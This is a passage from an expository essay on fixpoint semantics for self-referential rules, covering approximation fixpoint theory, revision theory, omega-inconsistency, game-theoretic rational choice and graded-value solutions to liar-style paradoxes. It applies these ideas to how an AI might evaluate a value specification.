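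*Analyzing Semantics of Aggregate Answer Set Programming Using Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (2021) also points out that, as a consequence, any stable model that an approximator for O yields agrees with all the ultimate well-founded verdicts. A designer who adopts those verdicts therefore doesn't rule out any stable model that a different approximator might produce.

Much recent work extends approximation fixpoint theory to richer specifications. *Approximation Fixpoint Theory with Refined Approximation Spaces* (2025) allows approximations finer than a lower and an upper bound, and notes that the Kripke-style, well-founded and stable semantics follow automatically once a suitable approximator is defined. *Approximation Fixpoint Theory as a Unifying Framework for Fuzzy Logic Programming Semantics* (2025) applies the theory to rules whose conclusions can hold to a degree, and *Paraconsistent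 Semantics for Extended Fuzzy Logic Programs via Approximation Fixpoint Theory* (2026) applies it to graded rules that may conflict. *From Time to Space* (2026) uses stable fixed points to give meaning to rules about predicates that take other predicates as arguments. A value specification would need something like this to define one way of judging options in terms of another.

*Bounding Fixed Points of Non-Monotone Processes* (2026) instead aims for more verdicts, with an algorithm that finds tighter bounds on the fixed points of O. Even the ultimate approximation can be coarse, and sometimes it rules out nothing. The paper applies the algorithm to program analysis, where a tighter bound is better, but this is less clear for values. The contributor's Curry clause and a truth-teller for z together have only one fixed point, and a perfectly tight bound would make z good. The well-founded semantics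 makes z not good and leaves e open.

### What the verdicts cost

For a finite file without variables, the well-founded semantics can be computed quickly. Each application of Γ takes time proportional to the number of mentions in the file, and the number of rounds is at most about the number of options. A file with 1,000 options and 10,000 mentions needs about ten million steps. Lonc and Truszczyński report that the Kripke-style verdicts take only linear time, and that most of the extra work goes into finding loops of options that support only one another. This search produces the verdict on the truth-teller. They give a faster algorithm for files in which no rule has more than one mention outside "not". XSB, a Prolog system, implements the well-founded semantics.

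Stable models are harder to find. According to *On the Expressibility of Stable Logic Programming*, Marek and Truszczyński showed in 1991 that deciding whether a finite file has one is *NP-complete*. A computer can check a proposed stable model quickly, but no known method can always quickly find one or establish that none exists. Solvers often work well in practice, but an AI that needs a stable model before it has any verdicts could have to wait for a search with no useful upper bound on its running time.

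The ultimate versions take still more computation because, like supervaluation, they require the evaluator to check a right-hand side under every filling of the gaps. This check can be as hard as an NP-complete problem, and the ultimate well-founded semantics needs polynomially many such checks. Denecker and colleagues showed that the computation takes only polynomial time for a large class of files, including all those in which no option has more than a fixed number of rules. Hand-written specifications would often belong to this class.

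These bounds don't hold for files with infinitely many options. In the earlier example, an endless chain of clauses makes x₀ good if a program P ever halts. If P never halts, the well-founded semantics makes x₀ not good instead of leaving a gap, but an evaluator that gave this answer for every such P would have to solve the halting problem.

### Choosing a semantics for values

For a value specification, the most important feature of a semantics is probably that it keeps the damage from a bad clause local, since reviewers cannot rule out every liar loop in advance. The well-founded semantics always gives a result, and a liar clause leaves undecided only the options whose support depends on it. A designer who prefers stable models could try to limit the damage by evaluating unconnected parts of the file separately, but a single clause about all the options in the file would connect those parts.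 *An Algebraic Notion of Conditional Independence, and Its Application to Knowledge Representation* (2024) develops a relevant notion of independence within approximation fixpoint theory.

Treating silence as "not good" is a strong commitment, but it helps a cautious author who wants to postpone a launch unless the launch has been found good. The rule "postponing ← not launch" makes postponing good if nobody has written a rule for the launch, or if the launch's only support is circular. If the launch has a liar clause, however, both options are open, and the author does not get the intended default. Counting open options as not good at the end would create the same mismatch between c and its clause as Kripke's closing off does.

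Treating silence as a negative verdict also lets later authors overturn earlier verdicts. Suppose x is good only because y has no support. Anyone who adds a rule that makes y good removes the verdict on x without changing the rule for x. An AI that has read half the file therefore cannot rely on the verdicts it has reached so far. If an option without a clause had a gap instead, as it could under Kripke's procedure, a later clause for it would add verdicts without removing any.

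The default is cautious only if the rules define what is good. If they define Bad(x) instead, and x counts as good when it is not bad, then an option that nobody thought about is good, and so is one whose only rule is "x is bad if x is bad". The evaluator handles both sets of rules in the same way, so whether a forgotten option is forbidden or allowed depends on whether the rules define "good" or "bad".

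## Revision theory and verdicts that survive repeated re-evaluation

Kripke's procedure starts with no verdicts and adds only those that the facts support. Revision theory starts with a complete guess, which classes every option as good or not good, and repeatedly uses the clauses to replace that guess with a new one. The verdicts to accept are those that eventually stop changing, whatever the first guess was. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta developed the idea independently and published it in 1982, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap gave it its standard form in a 1993 book.

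The theory drops the assumption that Good has the same value on both sides of a clause. Gupta and Belnap treat the clause as a definition. If the definition is circular, it determines only which options would be good if a given guess were right. The liar argument's two conditionals, "if c is not good, then c is good" and "if c is good, then c is not good", are then both correct steps from one guess to the next. A contradiction arises only if someone reads them as claims about a single, final verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* explains that the theory is meant to model this reasoning, not to block it.

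### Revising a guess

A *hypothesis* assigns "good" or "not good" to every option. In a *revision step*, the evaluator works out the right-hand side of every clause under the current hypothesis, using ordinary two-valued logic, and takes the results as the next hypothesis. This is the operation O from approximation fixpoint theory, applied to a single guess instead of a pair of bounds. An option is *stably good* in a revision sequence if every hypothesis from some stage on assigns it "good", and *stably not good* if every hypothesis from some stage on assigns it "not good".

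Starting from "nothing is good", the test clauses give:

| Clause | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) p | not good | good | good | good | good | good |
| (b) Good(a) | not good | not good | good | good | good | good |
| (c) liar | not good | good | not good | good | not good | flips at every step |
| (d) truth-teller | not good | not good | not good | not good | not good | not good |
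| (e) Curry, q false | not good | good | not good | good | not good | flips at every step |
| (f) Good(a) or Good(c) | not good | not good | good | good | good | good |
| (g) Good(c) or not Good(c) | not good | good | good | good | good | good |

A different starting hypothesis can change the lasting verdict only for option d, which keeps whatever verdict it starts with. Options a and g are good from stage 1 under any hypothesis, because the clause for a does not mention Good and the right-hand side for g is always true. Options b and f are good from stage 2 because a is good at stage 1. Since q is false, "if Good(e), then q" amounts to "not Good(e)", so the verdict on e reverses at every step, as it does for c. For these two options, the starting hypothesis affects only whether they are good at the odd stages or the even ones.

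In *Finite Circular Definitions*, Gupta calls a hypothesis *reflexive* if it recurs after some number of revision steps. Of the 128 hypotheses about the seven options, only the eight that make a, b, f and g good are reflexive. For a finite file, Gupta accepts exactly the claims that hold under every reflexive hypothesis.

Gupta and Belnap call a verdict *categorical* if it is stable and the same in every revision sequence. Options a, b, f and g are categorically good. The liar has no stable verdict in any sequence, whereas the truth-teller has a stable verdict in every sequence, though the verdict varies between sequences. This difference is enough to tell them apart. Kripke's least fixed point leaves both with a gap, so distinguishing them in his theory requires looking at the other fixed points.

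This contrast is less clear in longer loops. Suppose x is good iff y is good, and y is good iff x is good. If both start with the same verdict, they keep it. If only one starts as good, they swap verdicts at every step, so in that sequence a truth-teller loop oscillates just as a liar does. An evaluator that tried only one starting assignment could misclassify the loop.

### More verdicts than Kripke's least fixed point

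Each stage is an ordinary two-valued assignment, so classical logic holds throughout. Option g is therefore good, and so is the release that an author made conditional on no option being both good and not good. Supervaluation also gives these verdicts, but it allows "A or B" to be true when neither A nor B is. Revision theory has a milder form of this drawback, since either "Good(c)" or "not Good(c)" is true at every stage but neither is stably true.

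Every verdict that Kripke's procedure reaches also becomes stable in every revision sequence, even if the procedure uses supervaluation with unrestricted fillings. Once all the verdicts at one of Kripke's stages are stable in a revision sequence, each later hypothesis in the sequence fills the remaining gaps in some way. Supervaluation adds a verdict only if every filling supports it, so the next revision step gives the same verdict.

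Revision also gives some verdicts that supervaluation doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example of three sentences that have the same structure as these clauses:

- The conference is good iff the catering or the refund is good.
- The catering is good iff the conference is good.
- The refund is good iff the conference is not good.

Exactly one of the catering and the refund is good at stage 1, whatever verdict the conference has at the start. The conference is therefore good at stage 2, and from stage 3 on the catering is good and the refund is not. This is the only two-valued assignment that fits the clauses, and it matches how most people would reason. Kripke's least fixed point leaves all three options without a value.

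This looks like an advantage for the word "true", but less clearly so for a value specification, because no fact about the conference supports holding it. The conference is good only because the authors tied it to two follow-ups, one of which has to be good. Someone who wants every verdict to rest on facts outside the loop will prefer the gap.

The contributor who wants option z still cannot guarantee it by adding the Curry clause "Good(e) iff (if Good(e), then Good(z))" when the clause for z is a truth-teller. If z starts out good, e is good from stage 1. If z starts out not good, it stays not good, and e flips at every stage. The only fixed point makes both good, but the revision process never reaches it when z starts out not good.

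Gupta and Belnap object that Kripke's approach works only for languages in which "not" is weak. His "not A" has no value when A has none, and the construction fails if authors also have a stronger "not" that turns a gap into a truth. Revision theory has no gaps at any stage, so "not" has its usual meaning. But it has a revenge problem of its own, because an author can write

Good(m) iff m is not categorically good.

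If m is categorically good, the right-hand side is false, so m is not good at any stage from 1 on. If m is not categorically good, the right-hand side is true, so m is good from stage 1 on in every sequence, which makes it categorically good. The language must therefore leave out the word "categorically" as applied to the whole file, just as Kripke's language leaves out "has no value".

A cautious author who writes "postponing is good iff the launch is not good" is no better off. If the launch has the liar clause "the launch is good iff the launch is not good", the two clauses have the same right-hand side. From stage 1 on, the sequence therefore alternates between making both options good and making neither good. How an AI should act on an oscillating verdict is a separate question.

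### Limit rules and the systems S* and S#

A file with infinitely many clauses may need limit stages, as it does under Kripke's procedure. In the earlier chain, where y is good iff every xₙ is good, each xₙ is stably good by the first limit stage, ω, and y is good from stage ω + 1 onward.

Everyone agrees that a limit stage should keep the verdicts that have become stable. For options that are still changing, such as c, there are several competing *limit rules*:

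- Herzberger counts them as not good.
- Gupta's original rule of 1982 returns them to their verdicts at stage 0.
- Gupta and Belnap's rule of 1993 allows either verdict, so one start leads to many revision sequences.

The choice can matter even in a finite file. Add this clause to the test clauses:

Good(n) iff (Good(n), or neither c nor e is good).

Once n is good, it stays good. If c and e start with the same verdict, they are both not good at every other stage, so n is good by stage 2. If they start with opposite verdicts, exactly one of them is good at each finite stage, so n stays not good if it started that way. Herzberger's rule then makes both c and e not good at stage ω, so n is good from stage ω + 1 on. Gupta's original rule instead restores their starting verdicts at every limit stage, so n never becomes good. Thus n ends up good in every sequence under Herzberger's rule but not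 under Gupta's, and the clauses give no reason to prefer either rule.

Gupta and Belnap accept a verdict only if it holds in every sequence their liberal rule allows, so no single arbitrary choice can produce it. By that standard, n has no categorical verdict. The philosopher Aladdin Yaqūb thought the rule too liberal because some of its sequences contain what he called "artifacts". For example, two independent liar sentences can have matching truth values at every stage, which makes "the first is true iff the second is true" stable in those sequences. He proposed constraints that relate the choices at different limit stages. The same kind of accident can happen without any limit stages if a designer always starts from "nothing is good". Options c and e then get the same verdict at every stage, and an option that is good iff c and e agree is judged good only because of that starting point.

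The two best-known systems differ in how much disturbance they tolerate after a limit. *S\** accepts a claim if it is stably true in every revision sequence. *S#* requires only that the claim be *nearly stably* true in every sequence, which means that after some point it fails, if at all, only for finitely many steps after a limit stage. To see the difference, consider

- Good(s) iff Good(c)
- Good(t) iff exactly one of c and s is good.

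At each ordinary step, the verdict on c flips and s takes the verdict c had before, so exactly one of them is good. At a limit stage, the liberal rule can make both good. If it does, t is not good at the next stage but is good again from the stage after that. As a result, t is good under S# but has no verdict under S*.

When the clauses define "true" instead of "good", the same disturbance affects basic laws. The law "the negation of A is true iff A is not true" holds for every sentence A in the S# version of the theory, as do similar laws for "and" and "or", but not in the S* version. However, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philip Kremer argued in 2010 that when a language contains no vicious self-reference, truth always behaves classically under S* but not always under S#. Gupta and Belnap did not choose between the two systems.

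For a finite file, a designer can avoid the dispute by never using a limit stage. The reflexive hypotheses already include everything that keeps recurring under revision, and Gupta notes that accepting what holds under all of them is equivalent to S#.

### Rational choice in games

Rational choice is circular in a similar way, because what is rational for one player depends on what is rational for the other. Gupta credits André Chapuis with showing that finite circular definitions can yield theories of rational choice for certain games, and that these improve on earlier theories in some respects. Bruni (2018), in *Course notes on finite games and rational choice*, uses a definition that amounts to this:

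An action is rational for a player iff it is that player's best reply to an action that is rational for the other player.

A hypothesis now assigns one action to each player, and a revision step replaces each action with the best reply to the other player's action. Bruni first considers games without ties, where each action has exactly one best reply.

In one of his examples, two players, here called Ann and Ben, each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each gets −5. If neither does, each gets −2. If only one confesses, that player gets −3 and the other gets −10. The best reply to a confession is to confess, since −5 is better than −10, and the best reply to silence is to stay silent, since −2 is better than −3. The revision steps are:

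| Hypothesis | After one step |
|---|---|
| both confess | both confess |
| both stay silent | both stay silent |
| only Ann confesses | only Ben confesses |
| only Ben confesses | only Ann confesses |

Two hypotheses are fixed points, and the other two alternate forever. No action is rational in every sequence, so the definition provides no guidance to either player. Both players do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess, but the definition compares each action only with the same player's alternatives. The alternation arises because both players revise at once. If only Ann confessed and only she revised, she would switch to silence and the process would stop.

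Changing one payoff makes the definition decisive. If a player who confesses alone gets −1 instead of −3, confessing is the best reply to either action, so the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Every hypothesis then leads in one step to both players confessing. The provability guard led two FairBots to cooperate in the same game, but they could read each other's source code, which Ann and Ben cannot do.

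Bruni proves that in games without ties the fixed points are exactly the *equilibria*, the pairs of actions from which neither player gains by changing alone. He also argues, mistakenly, that every such game has one. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match while the second wins if they differ. Revision goes from heads-heads to heads-tails, tails-tails, tails-heads and back, so none of the four pairs is a fixed point. The theorem behind Bruni's argument guarantees a fixed point only as a set of actions. Here the empty set and the set of all four actions are both fixed points, but neither contains exactly one action per player.

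Matching pennies thus behaves like a liar loop, and the game with two equilibria like a truth-teller loop. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bruni and Giacomo Sillari developed the connection further in *A Rational Way of Playing* (2018).

### What several agents know

Specifications may also mention what different agents know, which brings back the paradox of the Knower. Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, gives a consistent theory of what several agents know, in which sentences about knowledge can refer to themselves. The theory uses a separate truth predicate to state the principle that every sentence an agent knows is true.

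The effect shows up in the earlier clause "Good(k) iff (if the AI knows that k is good, then q)". To derive the paradox, we supposed that the AI knows that k is good, and concluded that k is good and hence that q. In Gorbow's theory, the supposition implies only that the sentence "k is good" is true. We may assert a sentence once we have proved that it is true, but not when its truth only follows from a supposition, so the argument stops.

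To show that the theory is consistent, Gorbow uses a revision semantics that generalises Jaakko Hintikka's possible-worlds account, in which an agent knows whatever holds in every situation compatible with the agent's information. The theory can also define *common knowledge*, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This definition refers to common knowledge itself, and Gorbow uses a technique based on Löb's theorem to prove that it picks out a unique notion in a precise sense. The theory's axioms for truth, known as FS after Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard, have a serious defect.

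### Omega-inconsistency

A theory is *ω-inconsistent* if, for some property, it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on for each number, but also proves that not every number has it. No finite proof leads from these theorems to a contradiction, but they can't all be true of the ordinary whole numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates near stability with a series of sentences that shows how this can happen. As a value specification, it becomes an endless series of reviews:

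- Review 0 is good iff at least one review in the series is not good.
- Each later review is good iff the review before it is good.

If the starting hypothesis is that nothing is good, review 0 is good from stage 1, review 1 from stage 2, and so on, so all the reviews are good at stage ω. Review 0 then fails at stage ω + 1, because no review was failing at ω. At ω + 2, review 0 is good again and review 1 fails, and the failure then moves one review further along the series at each stage. By the next limit stage it has moved past every review, so all of them are good again and the pattern repeats.

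Each review fails for only one step after a limit, so S# counts each review as good. But at every stage except the limit stages, some review fails, so S# also accepts "not every review is good". Other starting points give the same result. An AI could ask about review 0, review 17 or any other and always get the verdict "good", yet get "not good" for a project that is good iff every review is good. S* avoids this because it gives no verdict on any review.

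The philosopher Vann McGee proved in 1985 that the problem affects a broad family of theories of truth. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, sets out the argument for any theory that includes basic arithmetic and meets four conditions:

- If the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true.
- It proves that a sentence and its negation are never both true.
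- It proves that if a conditional and its first half are true, so is its second half.
- It proves that if A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all true, then "A(n) for every number n" is true.

Call a sentence *ω-true* if it is true, it is true that it is true, and so on for every finite number of repetitions. The argument then runs as follows:

1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence W such that the theory proves "W iff W is not ω-true".
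2. Suppose W is ω-true. Then W is true, and by the first and third conditions it is true that W is not ω-true.
3. But if W is ω-true, then by the fourth condition it is also true that W is ω-true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 conflict with the second condition. So the theory proves that W is not ω-true, and hence it proves W.
5. By the first condition, the theory also proves that W is true, that it is true that W is true, and so on. These are the claims that together make W ω-true, and step 4 denies that they all hold.

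Stern also derives the result from Löb's theorem. If we add the rule for inferring a generalisation from its infinitely many instances, "ω-true" satisfies the same conditions as "provable", so Löb's theorem applies to it. The second condition amounts to the claim that ω-truth is consistent, and by Löb's theorem a consistent theory cannot prove this. McGee's result is then a variant of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

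FS meets all four conditions, so FS and Gorbow's extension of it are both ω-inconsistent. But Gorbow cites Volker Halbach's proof that a finite number of revisions, starting from the ordinary whole numbers, is enough to satisfy any finite part of FS. Since a proof uses only finitely many axioms and rules, FS never proves a false statement of pure arithmetic. An AI that used FS would go wrong only about truth, and only when it combined infinitely many theorems. This is still a drawback for a value specification, because authors want to write conditions like "every review is good". The problem cannot arise in a file with finitely many options, since an evaluator can check every instance of a generalisation within one hypothesis.

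### Proofs without a complete set of axioms

Gupta and Belnap asked whether some set of axioms and rules could generate exactly the claims that hold under S* or S# for a given definition, whatever the facts. Kremer (1993), in *The Gupta-Belnap systems S# and S∗ are not axiomatisable*, showed that this is impossible in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, under either system, some definition makes the set of these claims at least as complex as any Π¹₂ set. Aldo Antonelli later showed that no definition exceeds this level. Kripke's least fixed point under strong Kleene is only Π¹₁-complete, but that is already too complex for any program to generate. An AI that reasons about S* or S# by searching for proofs will therefore miss some verdicts, whichever sound axioms its designers choose.

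The result depends on definitions that need infinitely many stages. Gupta calls a definition *finite* if, for any given set of facts, there is a number of revision steps after which every starting hypothesis has become reflexive. For these definitions he and Belnap have a complete calculus, in which each line of a proof carries a whole number, or index, for a stage of revision:

1. The ordinary rules of classical logic apply to lines with the same index.
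2. From the right-hand side of a clause at index i, infer its left-hand side at index i + 1.
3. From the left-hand side at index i + 1, infer the right-hand side at index i.
4. A claim that doesn't mention Good may change its index freely.

The proof that g is good takes two lines. "Good(c) or not Good(c)" is a law of logic at index 0, so "Good(g)" follows at index 1. The Curry argument fails because it supposes Good(e) at index 1, and the clause then gives "if Good(e), then q" at index 0, where modus ponens would also need Good(e). The liar argument fails for the same reason, since "Good(c)" and "not Good(c)" occur at different indices and do not contradict each other.

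Gupta knew of no other treatment of finite definitions that keeps classical logic, avoids hierarchies and has a natural calculus. In the language of arithmetic, however, no program can decide for every definition whether it is finite. Maricarmen Martinez showed that a definition is finite if it uses only names, identity and predicates that apply to one thing at a time, but QACI's sums over universes would need a far richer vocabulary.

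### Cycles in a file of n clauses

A file of n clauses allows 2ⁿ hypotheses, and each hypothesis has exactly one successor, so every revision sequence enters a cycle within 2ⁿ steps. To find the categorical verdicts, an evaluator can follow every hypothesis to its cycle and keep the verdicts that are the same at every step of every cycle. The fraction of a cycle in which an option is good, such as half for c, could also serve as a probability.

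Some sets of clauses reach this bound. Suppose the first option reverses its verdict at every step, and each later option reverses its verdict whenever all the options before it are good. The verdicts then change like the digits of a binary number that goes up by one at each step, so the sequence visits all 2ⁿ hypotheses before it repeats. With 50 such clauses, a computer performing a million revision steps a second would take about 36 years to complete the cycle. Kripke's strong Kleene procedure needs at most 51 rounds for a file of that size, but it would leave all these options with a gap.

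An evaluator can often reduce the work by running Kripke's procedure first, since revision agrees with all of its verdicts. In the test file, this settles a, b and f and leaves c, d, e and g to revise. If the remaining options fall into groups that do not mention one another, the evaluator can revise each group separately. A hundred remaining options in ten groups of ten then require at most 10,240 hypotheses instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

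## Graded values and the desire to be badly off

Under revision, the liar clause flips between "good" and "not good" forever. If options could be good to a degree, an evaluator could give c a value halfway between the two. The philosopher Bradford Skow applied this idea to a similar paradox in moral philosophy about how well a person's life is going.

According to *desire-satisfaction theories*, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. In a simple version, a person's welfare at a given moment is the total intensity of their satisfied desires minus the total intensity of their frustrated ones. Only *intrinsic* desires, or desires for something for its own sake, count. *A paradox for some theories of welfare* (Bradley 2007) credits Fred Feldman with first pointing out the paradox in print, in 2004. Chris Heathwood discussed it at more length the following year.

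In *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, Skow (2009) describes someone who wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather but gets little of this, so these desires contribute −6 to their welfare. They also want, with intensity 10, to be badly off, which means having negative welfare. If this desire is satisfied, their welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, which is positive, so the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, their welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, which is negative, so the desire is satisfied.

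A value specification could run into this problem even if nobody wrote a liar clause. Suppose the designers define a good outcome as one in which people's lives go well, and they adopt this theory of welfare. One person's desire to be badly off then produces a contradiction exactly when their other desires contribute at least −10 and less than 10, so whether the specification works depends on how well those other desires are satisfied.

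Other theories of welfare have the same problem. Feldman described a form of hedonism on which a pleasure is worth more if the person is pleased about something true. In Bradley's example, a man has suffered pain worth −15 and takes pleasure in the thought that his life is a bad one. The pleasure is worth 20 if the thought is true and 10 if it is false. If the thought is true, his life is worth 5, which makes the thought false. If the thought is false, his life is worth −5, which makes the thought true. Simpler hedonism, which ignores whether the thought is true, avoids the paradox, but it implies that a lifetime of simulated successes is as good as a lifetime of real ones.

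### Denying that anyone has the desire

Heathwood replied that some paradoxes of desire don't involve welfare. If my only desire is that none of my desires be satisfied, it is satisfied if and only if it is not. Everyone has to deal with this case, and one option is to conclude from the contradiction that nobody can have such a desire. Perhaps nobody can want to be badly off in Skow's example either.

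Skow's best case for this reply relies on an account on which to desire something is to be disposed to bring about some possible worlds rather than others. Every desire then divides the possible worlds into wanted and unwanted ones. If the desire-satisfaction theory is true, no consistent division corresponds to wanting to be badly off in the example. A person may sincerely report this desire, but some other desire will fit their behaviour, such as a desire that none of their ordinary desires be satisfied.

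This has odd results. Suppose I want peanuts with intensity 20, want to be badly off with intensity 10, and am eating peanuts. My welfare is 10 and there is no contradiction. As I eat, my desire for peanuts weakens, and the contradiction appears once its intensity drops below 10. I would then have to stop wanting to be badly off and start wanting something else, although I would insist that only my appetite had changed.

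Skow's two-person version is harder to accept. Ann's only intrinsic desire is that Ben be well off, and Ben's only intrinsic desire is that Ann be badly off. Ann is then well off iff Ben is, and Ben is well off iff Ann is not. This is the two-clause liar loop again. To rule out this case, we would have to say that Ann cannot wish Ben well if he wishes her ill.

Bradley describes a version that arises within one life. A man who lives for two days wants on Tuesday that Wednesday go badly, and wants on Wednesday that Tuesday have gone well. Banning desires about one's life as a whole would not rule out this case. Bradley also rejects the counterpart of Tarski's levels, on which only desires that are not about other desires count towards welfare, because a smoker who wants to lose the desire to smoke seems better off when that desire goes.

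Another possibility is to count only the desires people would have if they were thinking clearly and knew the relevant facts. Skow notes that this seems to avoid the paradox, since such a person might not want to be badly off. But Bradley imagines a man who has done terrible things and, on reflection, wants his life to go badly because that would be just. If we object that he wants this only for the sake of justice, his desire for justice produces the same contradiction. Designers therefore can't assume that idealised deliberation will remove such desires.

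### Skow's continuous solution

Skow lets people have the desire and changes the theory instead. A desire can now have any degree of satisfaction from −1 (completely frustrated) to 1 (completely satisfied), and it contributes its intensity times that degree. Suppose, to begin with, that welfare W always lies between −M and M. The simplest rule gives the desire to be badly off degree 1 when W is −M and degree −1 when W is M, with a straight line between them, so the degree is −W/M. Then

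W = −6 + 10 × (−W/M), which gives W = −6M/(M + 10).

If M is 20, welfare is −4 and the desire is satisfied to degree 0.2. These values are consistent, since −6 + 10 × 0.2 = −4. The person is badly off, but a little less so than they would be without the desire.

The equation has a solution as long as the degree varies *continuously* with welfare. The straight line and the limits on welfare aren't essential. As W increases, the right-hand side falls from 4 to −16. It starts out greater than W and ends up less than W, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. In the original paradox, the right-hand side jumps from 4 to −16 when W reaches 0, so it never equals W.

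Continuity guarantees that a solution exists, but the solution depends on the curve. Suppose the desire is completely satisfied when welfare is below −1 and completely frustrated when it is above 1, and that satisfaction falls linearly in between. The same formula then applies with M = 1, and welfare is about −0.55 instead of −4. Skow has no general theory of how degrees of satisfaction depend on the facts. He asks, for example, how far a time of 3:01 satisfies a runner's desire to finish a marathon in three hours. Designers who used his method would have to choose the curves themselves.

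### Brouwer's theorem and many clauses

When several clauses mention one another, the evaluator has to find all their values together. Solving the clauses one at a time may not work, because the solution to one clause can jump when the value of another changes slightly. In the early twentieth century, Luitzen Brouwer proved a theorem that deals with all the clauses at once. Let a point be any list of n numbers between 0 and 1. *Brouwer's theorem* states that every continuous function from points to points leaves at least one point unchanged.

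For a file of n clauses, a point assigns a value to each option, and the function evaluates every right-hand side under that assignment. A point that the function leaves unchanged is a fixed point in the sense used throughout. *The Liar and Related Paradoxes* (Vezerides and Kehagias, 2018) uses this argument to show that any finite collection of sentences about one another's truth has a consistent assignment of graded values, provided that the rules for "and", "or" and "not" are continuous.

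Jan Łukasiewicz's logic provides suitable rules when it has a value for every number from 0 to 1 instead of just three:

- "Not A" has the value 1 − A.
- "A and B" has the lower of the two values, and "A or B" the higher.
- "If A, then B" has the value 1 − A + B, or 1 if that is lower, as in the three-valued version.

Terui (2026), in *On the Consistency of Naive Set Theories over Substructural and Fuzzy Logics*, uses Brouwer's theorem to prove that Łukasiewicz's logic remains consistent when sentences built from these connectives may refer to themselves in any way. Terui also shows that logics with only finitely many values become inconsistent under such self-reference. So do two other well-known logics of graded truth, because in both of them "if A, then 0 = 1" has the value 1 when A is 0 but drops to 0 as soon as A is positive. Any logic of the same kind that is stronger than Łukasiewicz's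 also becomes inconsistent.

With p equal to 1 and q equal to 0, the test clauses give:

| Clause | Equation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (a) p | a = 1 | 1 |
| (b) Good(a) | b = a | 1 |
| (c) liar | c = 1 − c | ½ |
| (d) truth-teller | d = d | anything from 0 to 1 |
| (e) Curry, q false | e = 1 − e | ½ |
| (f) Good(a) or Good(c) | f = the higher of a and c | 1 |
| (g) Good(c) or not Good(c) | g = the higher of c and 1 − c | ½ |

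The liar clause doesn't affect f. Option g gets only ½, so excluded middle doesn't fully hold. A different continuous "or", which adds the two values and caps the sum at 1, would make g completely good. But it would also make "Good(c) or Good(c)" completely true while "Good(c)" is only half true.

The Curry argument fails because it uses contraction, which is not valid here. When e is ½, "if Good(e), then (if Good(e), then q)" has the value 1, but "if Good(e), then q" has the value ½, so we cannot infer the second from the first. If the clause for option z is a truth-teller, the contributor's Curry clause for z has no effect, because for any value of z, e can take the value halfway between that value and 1.

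Graded values also give a consistent value to Moh's doubled conditional, which has none in the three-valued logic. Option h gets ⅔, since the inner conditional is then ⅓ and the outer one is 1 − ⅔ + ⅓ = ⅔. With three nested conditionals the value is ¾, and with 99 it is 0.99. Yet q is "0 = 1", and nothing about the option supports so high a score. Terui proves that for every fraction above 0 and up to 1, some self-referring sentence can have only that value. A reviewer would notice a clause that made an option good iff 2 + 2 = 4, but could easily miss one that reached 0.99 this way.

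### Finding the values

Repeated recalculation may not find a solution even when one exists. Suppose an evaluator starts the liar clause at V = 0 and repeatedly replaces V with 1 − V. It gets 1, then 0, then 1, as in a revision sequence. Starting from 0.3, it gets 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and so on. Each step moves V to the other side of ½, at the same distance, so the evaluator never reaches the solution, ½, unless it starts there.

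Discounting avoids this because each step shrinks distances, as Banach's theorem requires. Brouwer's theorem requires only continuity, so there may be several solutions, and repeated evaluation may not approach any of them. In Skow's example, whether it does depends on M. If M is 20, recalculating welfare from 0 gives −6, −3, −4.5, −3.75 and so on, converging to −4. If M is 10, the solution is −3, but the same calculation alternates between −6 and 0.

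The evaluator can avoid this by moving each value only part of the way from its current level to the newly calculated one, as Vezerides and Kehagias suggest. If the evaluator moves V a quarter of the way each time, the liar clause goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on towards ½. They compare this to a person who adjusts their beliefs a little at a time. The philosopher Patrick Grim and his colleagues had studied full recalculation and found sets of sentences whose values oscillate or vary chaotically. Vezerides and Kehagias attribute this behaviour to the method of calculation rather than to the sentences. But their method isn't guaranteed to find every solution, and no known method finds Brouwer fixed points quickly in every case.

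### Sharp thresholds

Graded evaluation fails when a clause contains a jump. Skow accepts that on his theory nobody can have a "sharp cut-off" desire to be badly off, one that is completely satisfied if welfare is even slightly negative and not satisfied at all otherwise. Someone might object that they know they have had this desire, because only learning that their welfare was negative would have satisfied them. Skow replies that this confuses a desire being satisfied with a person feeling satisfied, since a desire can be satisfied without the person ever finding out.

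Whatever we think of this reply, it doesn't help with a written specification, because an author can write a threshold, as in the QACI answer that uses 0.5. The designers could replace that threshold with a slope that falls from 1 at a Score of 0.48 to 0 at 0.52. In the earlier case, where the other answers contribute 0.45, the Score is then 0.5 and the troublesome answer gives the action ½. This result is sensible, but it depends on replacing what the author wrote.

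A commenter raised a similar objection to *Infinitesimally False*, a forum post on graded theories of truth, pointing out that "this sentence has truth value 0" is paradoxical however many values there are. The reply was that the theory can handle only continuous conditions, and that this is a real compromise but a smaller one than many other theories require. The compromise may be larger for an AI, because it must eventually either take an action or not. If it takes every action with a value of at least 0.5, then "Good(x) iff the AI does not take x" reintroduces the discontinuity, at least if the AI cannot choose at random.

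### Truth-tellers with graded values

The truth-teller clause now has infinitely many solutions instead of two. For sentences built only from "and", "or", "not" and claims that other sentences are true or false, Vezerides and Kehagias prove that giving every sentence the value ½ is always consistent. An evaluator could therefore return ½ for every option in such a file without contradicting any clause, but the result would be useless.

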